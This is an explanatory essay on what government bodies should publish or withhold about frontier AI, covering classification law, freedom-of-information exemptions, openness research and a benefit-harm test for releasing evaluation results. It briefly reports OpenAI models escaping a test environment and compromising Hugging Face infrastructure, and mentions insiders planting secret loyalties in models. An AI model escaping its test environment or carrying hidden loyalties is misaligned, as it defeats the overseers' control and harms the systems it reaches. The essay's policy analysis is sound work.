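# What a government body should publish and withhold about AI: capabilities, forecasts, defence uses, threats and development methods

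## The decision and the information it concerns

Governments in several countries now test AI models before the public can use them. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, and examine them with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Officials who hold the results must then decide who may read them.

Suppose testers at a government institute give an unreleased AI model access to a simulated company network and tell it to break in, move from machine to machine and take over the server that controls the rest. The model completes the attack, which earlier models failed to finish, and its developer plans to release it in six weeks. Companies that run real networks would want to know about the result before the release, as would legislators working on a law about such models and a fair number of ordinary citizens.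 But the developer considers much of what the testers saw to be its property, and a criminal could learn something from the log of a successful run. The official who decides what to publish can release one sentence, a table of scores, the whole log or nothing, and can give different readers different versions.

### Who decides, and how they come to know

Testing institutes are most directly concerned. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI stopped publishing its model evaluations in 2026, and press reports from November 2026 call it CAISSI. Defence ministries choose what to reveal about the AI they buy and build. Intelligence and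 cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, hold information about attackers. Some of it is classified, meaning the government has formally marked it secret and can punish anyone who discloses it without permission. Regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office receive reports from companies.

These bodies also share their findings. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts among the groups the institute discusses its results with. Several organisations may therefore have a copy of a finding, and a view on whether to publish it, before anyone asks whether the public may see it.

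Information reaches a government in roughly four ways. One is through its own tests. It can test a model already on the market without permission, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, which so far has mostly come through voluntary agreements. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which followed earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, and developers also provide versions with weakened safeguards, so a result may describe a version that customers will never use.

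There is now dispute over how voluntary this is. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that "voluntary" has lost its meaning because the administration used export controls against Anthropic, and other developers can draw their own conclusions from that.

Legal duties are another source of information. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office as well as the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three US states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, documents in which developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring large developers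 to undergo a yearly independent audit, publish a redacted report of it and send the report to federal officials, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

The government depends on public sources and intelligence work to learn about developers abroad that owe it no report and have signed no agreement with it. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to improve how they collect and analyse information on foreign AI development. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists classified intelligence and secure computing environments among the federal government resources that no private company can replicate.

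How a government body obtained information matters when someone wants to publish it. A score from the government's own test of a public model carries few obligations to others. But the government may instead have obtained the same score by promising a developer confidentiality, or from a source whom publication would expose.

### Five categories of information

Most of what these bodies know about AI falls under one of five headings.

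- Model capabilities are what a model can do now. The completed network attack is an example.
- Forecasts concern what later models will do, and when. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, offers one in general terms: Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months, which puts it in many more hands.
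- Defence applications are the uses that armed forces make of AI or plan to make. The Center for American Progress mentions OpenAI's contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems. Anyone can know that the contract exists, while the work done on those systems is another matter.
- National-security threats add an actor and a target to a capability. An intelligence assessment that a foreign service is using a particular model to look for flaws in the power grid would belong here. The actor can also be the software itself, as in the Hugging Face breach.
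- Development details are the algorithms, training methods, data recipes and engineering knowledge that would help someone build a comparable model. A new architecture that learns as much from half the data would be one.

Model weights, the trained numerical parameters, are closely related to development details but worth treating separately. Someone who steals the weights has the finished model, while someone who steals only the development details still needs a great deal of computing power to train one.

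The categories overlap in practice. The network test yields a capability finding. Plotted against the results of earlier models, that finding also supports a forecast, and if an agency learns that a hostile group has access to the model, it becomes part of a threat assessment. Testers who worked closely with the developer may also have learned development details. One file can easily contain all of this, so an official who sorts information by category will have to classify each paragraph separately.

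Some government information also fits none of the five categories. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in early August 2026 and declined to make it public. Americans for Responsible Innovation complain that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". In these cases the government is keeping its own rules for acting secret, rather than facts about a model or a company's property.

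### How much, and to whom

"Publish the result" can mean very different things. For the network attack, the official could stop at any of these levels of detail:

1. A headline finding: an unreleased model completed a simulated attack on a company network.
2. Scores: it succeeded in six attempts out of ten, and its predecessor in none.
3. Methods: how long each attempt lasted, which tools the model had, what hints the testers gave, whether anybody was defending the network.
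4. Test items and transcripts: the design of the network itself, and the log of every command the model issued.

Each further level of detail lets an outsider check more of the claim. Readers have to take a headline on trust, and even a score of six out of ten is hard to interpret without the methods, which would show, for example, whether the target network was defended (an undefended one is much easier to attack). But the log of a successful attack comes close to a set of instructions, and once the test items are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the test unreliable for the next model.

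UK AISI's trends report is fairly near the top of this list. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says it presents aggregated results that illustrate high-level trends. Laws on company disclosure make a similar compromise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares US state bills with international rules and finds that many require developers to publish their safety protocols, often with redactions.

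Documents at any level are also arguably less informative than using the model itself. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to a scenario project about the coming decades of AI, ranks direct use of a model above evaluation results and descriptions of its behaviour as a way of learning what it is like. The public can already use a released model, but everyone outside the institute and the company depends on what the official allows to be published about the model in the example.

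Readers range from the general public to cleared officials, whom the government has vetted to read classified material. Between them are outside researchers, operators of hospitals and power stations, legislators and their staff, other regulators, allied governments, rival AI companies and the developer of the model. The developer knows more about the model than anyone, yet if the test took place in a classified setting, its own engineers may lack permission to read the full result. An agency practises tiered disclosure when it prepares separate versions for separate readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

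The *AI 2040* plan compares three levels of disclosure. If a few officials keep everything to themselves, the only informed experts they can consult work for the companies they are trying to regulate. If academics and rival companies are given access under confidentiality, competitors have a reason to point out each other's recklessness, but they share an interest in light regulation, and the government has to pick the right experts. If everything is published, anyone can find mistakes, and officials can draw on analysis they did not have to commission.

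### The common answer and who has written it down

A common answer is to decide by category what to publish. The government describes capabilities, forecasts, defence applications and threats in general terms, and withholds algorithms and development techniques. This approach is attractive partly because it is easy to apply. It also tells people what AI can do and what it may do to them without teaching them how to build it.

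The closest thing to it in print is an article Ball wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. They had disagreed about SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and looked for measures both could support. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Time, 2024) proposed that when a company first sees a major new capability in one of its models, the public should learn that the capability exists, but not necessarily how the company achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, could announce it without naming the company.

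This covers capabilities and development details. The article does not discuss defence applications or threats, and it touches on forecasts only through its general aim of showing the public what to expect of future systems. Its duties also fall on companies, though they might release the information through the government. The line between "what" and "how" has exceptions, because Ball and Kokotajlo also want companies to publish some information about development. This includes their safety cases (the arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe) and the goals and principles they train their models to follow, with redactions where these touch on intellectual property.

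The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since stopped work for lack of funding, drafted two model bills, but its summaries of them do not divide the government's findings into public and secret. The summary of the earlier bill, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes a new federal agency with powers of monitoring, analysis and reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of that bill, *On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, lists a yearly report to Congress with statistics. It also notes that the agency would judge an application to train a powerful model partly on the developer's plan for who, inside the company and in government, gets which information and when. This rule about audiences is a rather good idea, but it does not tell the agency what to publish. For the later bill, the Center for AI Policy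 (2025) describes a team of government experts who would track AI trends and supply intelligence to federal agencies.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, for instance because senior officials have exclusive access to systems that nobody else knows about. It recommends that AI projects share information about capabilities, the specifications of intended model behaviour and how they use their computing power, and that governments build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. It also calls for strong information security, with the stated purpose of stopping insiders from planting secret loyalties in a model or reaching a version without safeguards. The security recommendation does not mention keeping algorithms from the public.

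None of these texts sets out the five-part division, so it is better to treat it as a working assumption with partial support in published work than as a worked-out proposal.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is a detailed proposal for nearly the reverse. It favours "total research transparency", under which almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs at frontier projects would be public at once. Weights, some training data and some of the settings for training runs would stay secret. The proposal is part of a larger plan in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance, so an official in 2026 could not apply it directly. Kokotajlo, whom Lawfare interviewed about AI 2040, is associated with both that project and an article that would spare companies from revealing their methods.

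The plan also compares weaker versions. In one, researchers work inside a security boundary and auditors send out redacted reports. In another, the researchers may not leave or communicate at all. The plan very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% with redacted reports and 14% with the researchers confined. If the 47% figure is close to right, redaction protects much less than one would hope, mainly because people can remember an algorithm after they leave.

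### Reasons on each side

The first argument for publishing is that most people know little about AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* notes that decision-makers in government, industry and civil society often lack essential information even about current systems. Ball and Kokotajlo think that an uninformed public may pass clueless laws or fail to pass necessary ones. They also think that confining knowledge to a few companies and the top of the executive gives them a power that a republic should not tolerate. The UK government gives milder reasons for publishing its test findings: public understanding, trust and a responsible debate. Senator Richard Blumenthal, in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, wants federal testing partly so that the public has the information to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. Secrecy also burdens outside evaluators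 such as METR, which measures how well models work on their own. The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* complains that these evaluators must justify in advance everything they want to share.

Most reasons for withholding information concern who else might read it. Detailed results can help an attacker, and a delay gives defenders time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations strengthen their defences before it deployed a model with much better hacking skills. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* calls this a useful precedent but notes that it left a handful of private people to decide who could prepare. Publishing development details would also help rivals and covert projects catch up. These details are commercially valuable too, and a developer that sees its methods in a government report may not volunteer its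 next model for testing. The *AI 2040* plan concedes that openness would help covert projects but recommends it anyway, because it considers bad regulation the greater danger. Someone more worried about covert projects could accept most of the plan's reasoning and still keep the algorithms secret.

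## First step: what secrecy law requires and who decides

An official who wants to publish a finding about AI may have no legal choice. The law requires some information to stay secret and forbids agencies to make other information secret, regardless of the good that release would do or what the agencies would prefer. Officials can weigh benefit and harm only for the information these rules don't cover.

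### What an American official may classify

Most classification in the United States rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009. The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office, which is part of the National Archives and oversees the classification system, applies it to current appeals in *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026). A president can rewrite such an order without Congress. Lauren Harper argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that Congress should set the rules itself, because decades of executive discretion have produced too many secrets.

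The text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. It allows an official to classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official can identify or describe damage to national security that could reasonably follow from unauthorised disclosure.

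Few people meet the first condition. The president, the vice president and agency heads have the authority, as do officials to whom they delegate it in writing. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The figure for 2011 was 2,362, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). If a government tester without the authority thinks a result needs classifying, they must protect it and send it to an agency that has the authority and knows the subject, which then has 30 days to decide.

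Most classified documents, however, come from people who make no such decision. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material must carry over its marking, which officials call derivative classification, so one careless original decision can affect many later documents. In fiscal year 2017, the last with a government-wide count, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

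The list of subjects is broad. It includes military plans, intelligence activities, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. An official could fit almost any evaluation of a frontier model under the last of these, so the main limit on classification is the requirement to describe the damage. For the simulated network attack, an official could meet this requirement by explaining that the log shows how to take over a server that power companies also use, but not by saying only that AI is sensitive. The expected damage also determines the classification level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt must leave the information unclassified, though nobody can enforce this rule in court.

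The order presumes that leaking a foreign government's information causes damage, so if UK AISI gives CAISI a result in confidence, CAISI cannot decide on its own to publish it.

The order also forbids agencies to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or organisation, or to restrain competition. If testers set up an evaluation badly and had to discard half the runs, that mistake alone is not a ground for secrecy. Agencies may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. But they may classify a compilation of harmless items if together the items reveal something damaging. A table of the weaknesses that many models found in one kind of equipment might qualify.

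Every original decision to classify information must name a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official cannot name an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value then become public automatically, with exemptions for matters such as human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Ten years is far too long for most findings about an AI model. Naming an event is more useful here, since an official could mark a finding for release on the day a software company fixes the flaw that the model exploited.

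### Why a company's research usually falls outside

A developer that invents a better training method with its own money owns that method. Because the government did not produce it, an official cannot classify it under the order, even if it would be valuable to a rival state. An official may be able to classify the method if the developer invented it under a defence contract. The same applies to results from the government's own tests of a company's model, because the government produced the results even though the company owns the model.

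The order applies less clearly to confidential documents that a developer sends to a testing institute. It defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, so receiving a copy does not obviously give the government control of what a company wrote. The company may still have a strong claim to confidentiality, but it would come from trade-secret law or a contract.

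Two statutes do apply to private work. The Atomic Energy Act covers "restricted data", meaning information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is "born secret", so it is restricted from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, unless the government removes it from the category. The government has interpreted the Act as covering even information that private individuals work out for themselves. Under that interpretation, a model that produced weapon-design details during a test could create restricted data on a company's server.

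The other statute, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, applies to patent applications. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent, even if the inventor never took government money. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor may claim compensation. The Act has a limited effect on AI because a company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets doesn't file patent applications for them.

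### The *Progressive* case and "born secret" AI research

The main court test of the born-secret idea came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a journalist, had worked out a good deal about the design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to plants. The government wanted a prior restraint, an order blocking speech before it is published, which American courts almost never allow. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

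Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction anyway. He distinguished technical information about a weapon from a historical account, and he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed, but within months, before the appeals court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher with much of the same material. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article. One trial judge therefore accepted the argument for hydrogen bombs, but no higher court has settled whether the born-secret rule can bind private people who use public sources.

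Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for Congress to pass a similar law for AI. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which are concerned with severe AI risks. Under their scheme, certain agencies could classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government, and researchers would publish their findings once the government had declassified them. This is somewhat milder than a true born-secret rule, under which research would be secret without any agency having to classify it.

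Their best historical evidence predates the Act. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists voluntarily withheld several papers, including one with measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding that one result may have delayed Germany's work by years. But this was a small group of scientists who chose secrecy themselves, in wartime, and a law that imposed it on thousands of AI researchers would face different problems.

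Mark and Scher concede that classifying AI research raises a serious constitutional problem. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research as speech, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Classification would then be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would have trouble showing that a paper on a cheaper way to train models poses such a threat, because readers would still have to train a model before they could hurt anyone, and the harm might never come.

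Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Among other authorities, they cite *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program, in which a district court treated software as speech and a licensing rule as a prior restraint. They stress that the ruling doesn't bind other courts. If they are right, the government has more legal freedom to control weights than algorithms, which is a problem for a policy that relies on withholding algorithms.

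### When someone requests the document

If a journalist requests a classified government evaluation under the US Freedom of Information Act, the agency may invoke Exemption 1. The exemption, as reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, covers information that an executive order authorises agencies to keep secret and that is "in fact properly classified" under that order. In principle, then, marking a document as classified is not enough to justify withholding it. The agency must also release any part that it can reasonably separate from the secret part.

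Two provisions of the executive order weaken the requester's position. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the record's existence is classified. It may also classify an unclassified document, such as a test report, after someone requests it, provided that the agency has not officially released the information and a senior official takes part in the decision.

Britain handles this differently. Secret and Top Secret are administrative markings there, and a marking alone does not justify a refusal under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The department has to fit the information under an exemption:

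- Section 23 covers information that the security and intelligence bodies supplied or that relates to them. It is absolute, so the department does not weigh the public interest.
- Section 24 covers other information if withholding it is required to safeguard national security. The department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater.
- Section 26 covers information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice defence or the armed forces. The same public-interest test applies.

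The first of these could matter a great deal for AI testing, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, a listed intelligence body. UK AISI may therefore be able to refuse a request for work it did with the centre without weighing the public interest in disclosure. For an evaluation it ran alone, UK AISI would have to argue that the case for secrecy outweighs that interest. A minister can certify that section 23 or 24 applies, and a tribunal can review the certificate. In ordinary cases, a requester first complains to the Information Commissioner.

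### Challenging a secret

In the United States, anyone with authorised access who believes a marking is wrong can challenge it, and the order protects them from retribution. Outsiders can ask the agency to review a particular document. If the agency does not answer within a year, or leaves an internal appeal unanswered for 180 days, they can take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's decisions set precedents that agencies must write into their classification guides.

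This would be a good system if it were faster. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, in fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 of these appeals, closed 44 for other reasons, received 34 new ones and had about 1,200 pending. At that net rate, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years. Two of the decided cases have file numbers from 2014 and 2015. If a model reaches customers in six weeks, the initial decision to classify is in practice final.

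Other reviewers can apply pressure. The Public Interest Declassification Board, whose nine members the president and congressional leaders appoint, advises on records that members of Congress ask it to examine. This can also be slow. According to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), it was still seeking the release of interviews and an intelligence summary from the inquiry into the attacks of September 2001. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can examine whether staff classify properly. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, required them to do two rounds of such checks.

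Judges can also read a disputed document in private and decide for themselves whether Exemption 1 applies, but they usually defer to an agency's sworn explanation of the danger of releasing it. AI testing can also end up in court over issues other than secrecy, and in 2026 a lawsuit challenged the US testing framework.

Officials can also release secrets voluntarily. An agency head may declassify properly classified information in exceptional cases if the public interest outweighs the damage, and the director of national intelligence can declassify intelligence matters after consulting the agency concerned. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported that the president gave his acting intelligence director very broad permission to declassify. A former official warned that using it carelessly could expose cyber exploits and get people killed, so broad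 discretion can lead to too much disclosure as well as too much secrecy.

### How much is secret without good reason

Nobody has a reliable overall rate of over-classification. Thomas Kean, who chaired the inquiry into the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. Carol Haave, a Pentagon official, put the share at around half in 2004. Both figures are impressions from people who had read a lot of classified material, rather than estimates from a random sample.

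Inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine classification guides line by line and found fault with eight. The guides came from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. CAISI is part of Commerce, so the problem is relevant to AI testing. The inspectors also examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34%, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure does not measure how often agencies over-classify.

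The agencies' record looks worse on appeal. Of 33 documents the panel reviewed in 2024, it released 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld secrecy for 7. But people choose which documents to appeal, and some of these concerned Laos in 1961 and the Gulf War of 1991. These appeals are therefore decent evidence that agencies keep old documents secret too long, but only weak evidence about new ones.

The military has made similar complaints about itself. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an Air Force notice from August 2026 cited high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million pages. The Air Force was seeking software to fix these problems, so it had some reason to stress them.

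Outsiders can rarely inspect a secret, but a reader with access can look for signs of overclassification. The stated reason for classification may name a subject without identifying any damage that disclosure would cause. Every paragraph may be marked at the level of the most sensitive one, or the end date may be 25 years away for a flaw due to be repaired next month. Two agencies may disagree about the same text, as the Knight First Amendment Institute says the State Department and the CIA have done. Official publication elsewhere is also a sign, but a leak is not, because the order keeps leaked information classified.

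### One evaluation report, paragraph by paragraph

The order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to use a classified annex if the secret part is small. Suppose CAISI writes a report on the network attack, and the simulated network contained control software that real power companies use. Suppose the report also mentions a classified process that a presidential order of June 2026 created. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes that process as benchmarking to decide which models qualify for voluntary government review.

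| Paragraph | Where it goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network. | Public summary | It is hard to describe any damage from a sentence this general. |
| 2. It succeeded in six attempts out of ten, its predecessor in none. | Public summary | The scores show progress without showing how to attack anything. |
| 3. Nobody defended the network, and each attempt had a time limit. | Public summary | Readers need this to interpret the scores. |
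| 4. The model used an unrepaired flaw in the control software. | Annex, until the repair is available | An attacker could use the flaw against real infrastructure. |
| 5. The log of commands. | Split | The commands that exploit the flaw go in the annex. The rest needs its own justification. |
| 6. A foreign group has tried to obtain the model. | Annex | The intelligence agency has already classified this, and CAISI must keep the marking. |
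| 7. The model exceeds the government's benchmark for review. | Annex, if the benchmark is classified | The sentence would reveal part of the benchmark. |
| 8. The developer explains the training method behind the improvement. | Neither, without the developer's consent | The company owns it, so the order does not apply, but trade-secret law may. |
| 9. Testers left a password in a shared folder during two successful runs. | Public summary | The order forbids classification to hide an error. |

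An embarrassed agency would want to move the ninth paragraph more than any other. Without it, readers would not know that the password may have contributed to two of the six successes out of ten.

Paragraph 5 is the hardest to sort. Once the commands that exploit the flaw are in the annex, the rest of the log may contain only textbook security techniques, or an unusually effective combination of them. An official who cannot describe the damage that releasing it would cause has to leave that part unclassified. CAISI could still decline to post it on its website, but if a journalist asked for it, CAISI would need a reason other than secrecy law to refuse.

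## Second step: weighing the benefit and harm of releasing one item

When secrecy law leaves a choice, as it may for part of the attack log, the official has to compare how much publication would help honest readers with how much it would help people who want to cause harm. Most of the ideas for this comparison come from two papers on openness in AI research.

### Different kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that sharing science and source code has different effects from sharing safety techniques, capabilities or goals, so a project can sensibly be open about some of these and closed about others. He was writing about developers rather than governments, and mostly about a future in which somebody is close to building AI that far exceeds human abilities.

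He worries most about releasing science and code. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. If the leader in such a close race paused for six months to make its system controllable, a less careful rival could overtake it. The same could happen if the leader adopted a safety measure that made its system much slower.

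Supporters of openness reply that secrecy could let a few people control the technology, a fear that Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers justified. Bostrom agrees that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but he thinks coordinating against shared dangers would be harder with more independent actors. Some hope that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, but Bostrom answers that systems built from the same public code may all have the same flaw. He is more sympathetic to early openness, because anything a developer publishes long before the dangerous period would probably have spread by then anyway.

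He has fewer objections to openness about capabilities, which helps outsiders plan and helps a government see when it needs to step in, though it may also spur competitors. He generally welcomes openness about goals because it can build trust, and he calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

Bostrom also notes that people can plan for advanced AI if they know a project's capabilities and intentions, even without the technical details. This is a good theoretical argument for publishing capabilities while withholding algorithms. But many safety techniques are training methods, so a government that withheld every development detail would also withhold some of the information he most wants developers to share.

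### Whether attackers or defenders learn more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask the narrower question of whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders.

Publishing knowledge helps attackers only if they can use it and could not have obtained it another way. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A well-funded intelligence service may have worked it out already, and a novice may not understand it. Who gains also depends on the form of publication. A scientific insight mostly helps strong research groups, ready-made code helps weaker ones, and model weights help those who can't pay for training.

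Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new and leads more people to look for a solution, provided that a solution exists and they can distribute it at a reasonable cost. Publishing a software flaw tends to help because a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publishing nuclear engineering helps defenders even less, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't show them how to build better bunkers.

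Shevlane and Dafoe see much AI misuse as more like exploiting a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software, because it takes advantage of ordinary social habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

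Others disagreed at the time. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model that writes fake news, because they expected malicious actors to build their own and thought defenders needed a model to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had partly held back, to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable, and that many people who can rebuild a model from a paper could not have come up with the idea themselves.

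Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism applies less to the simulated network attack, because companies can repair software and separate their networks. It applies more to a finding that a model is very good at impersonating people. They also consider only security benefits, so an official has to add others, such as economic growth and civilian control of science.

They cite earlier work by Shapiro and Siegel on whether a government should publish weaknesses in, for example, commercial nuclear power plants, a problem closer to the official's own. Shapiro and Siegel found that the answer depends on how likely attackers are to already know about the weaknesses, and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix more of them.

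### The test as an inequality

These arguments lead to four questions. Who gains from the information? What would a misuser learn that is not already available? How long would that advantage last? Can defenders act on the information?

The official should ask them about each additional level of detail. The next level should go out if

**P + D > (N × L × T) + C**

where

- **P** is the value of the added detail to the public, legislators and researchers, apart from its use in defence.
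- **D** is the harm that defenders would prevent because they had the detail. It covers only attacks that would have happened without the release.
- **N** is the share of the useful content that misusers could not already get, from 0 (all of it is available) to 1 (none of it is).
- **L** is the expected extra harm per month if misusers gained all of that content from the release.
- **T** is the number of months the advantage lasts, until misusers could get the same thing elsewhere or defenders close the weakness.
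- **C** is any other cost, such as a test that no longer works or a developer that stops cooperating.

P, D, C and L × T have to be in the same unit. The official could use money, but a rough points scale is often enough.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to parts of N and T. They think researchers shouldn't justify publishing by saying that similar work exists or that another group will publish soon, since everybody could use the same excuse. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule when several testing institutes hold the same result. UK AISI, for example, shouldn't justify releasing a dangerous log by saying that CAISI will probably release it. The rule is less convincing when anyone can already download a model that does the same thing, because that model will stay available even if the institutes withhold their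 results. The official should therefore count what is already public, and count future releases only if they will happen regardless of what the institutes do.

D is easy to overestimate. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos disagrees in the same article, saying that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. An official should therefore base D on what the slowest important defender could do with the information before T runs out.

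### An example with invented numbers

The table applies the test to the network attack, using invented numbers. The official expects misusers' advantage to last five months, so T is 5 for every level. L is 10 points a month for the first three levels and 30 for the last, because a full log is much more useful to an attacker.

| Level added | P | D | N | N × L × T | C | Net gain from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
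| 1. Headline finding | 30 | 20 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | +43 |
| 2. Scores | 15 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | +12 |
| 3. Methods | 12 | 8 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 4. Test items and transcripts | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 90 | 25 | −99 |

The official publishes the first three levels, for a net gain of 61 points, and stops there because the fourth would add 115 points of harm and 16 of benefit.

Publishing all four levels has a net value of −38, so an official who considered only "everything or nothing" would publish nothing and lose the 61 points. People who argue for secrecy often make the same mistake. They show that the most detailed version is dangerous and then treat the headline as equally dangerous.

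The third level is a close decision, and a somewhat higher estimate of harm would reverse it. The fourth isn't close, so the official can reject it without precise numbers. Publishing is harder to reverse than withholding, which is a reason to wait when benefit and harm are nearly equal. But the model reaches customers in six weeks, and a warning after that would be much less useful.

### What misusers can already get

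N and T depend heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once such a model can complete the attack, a criminal can produce a similar log at home.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

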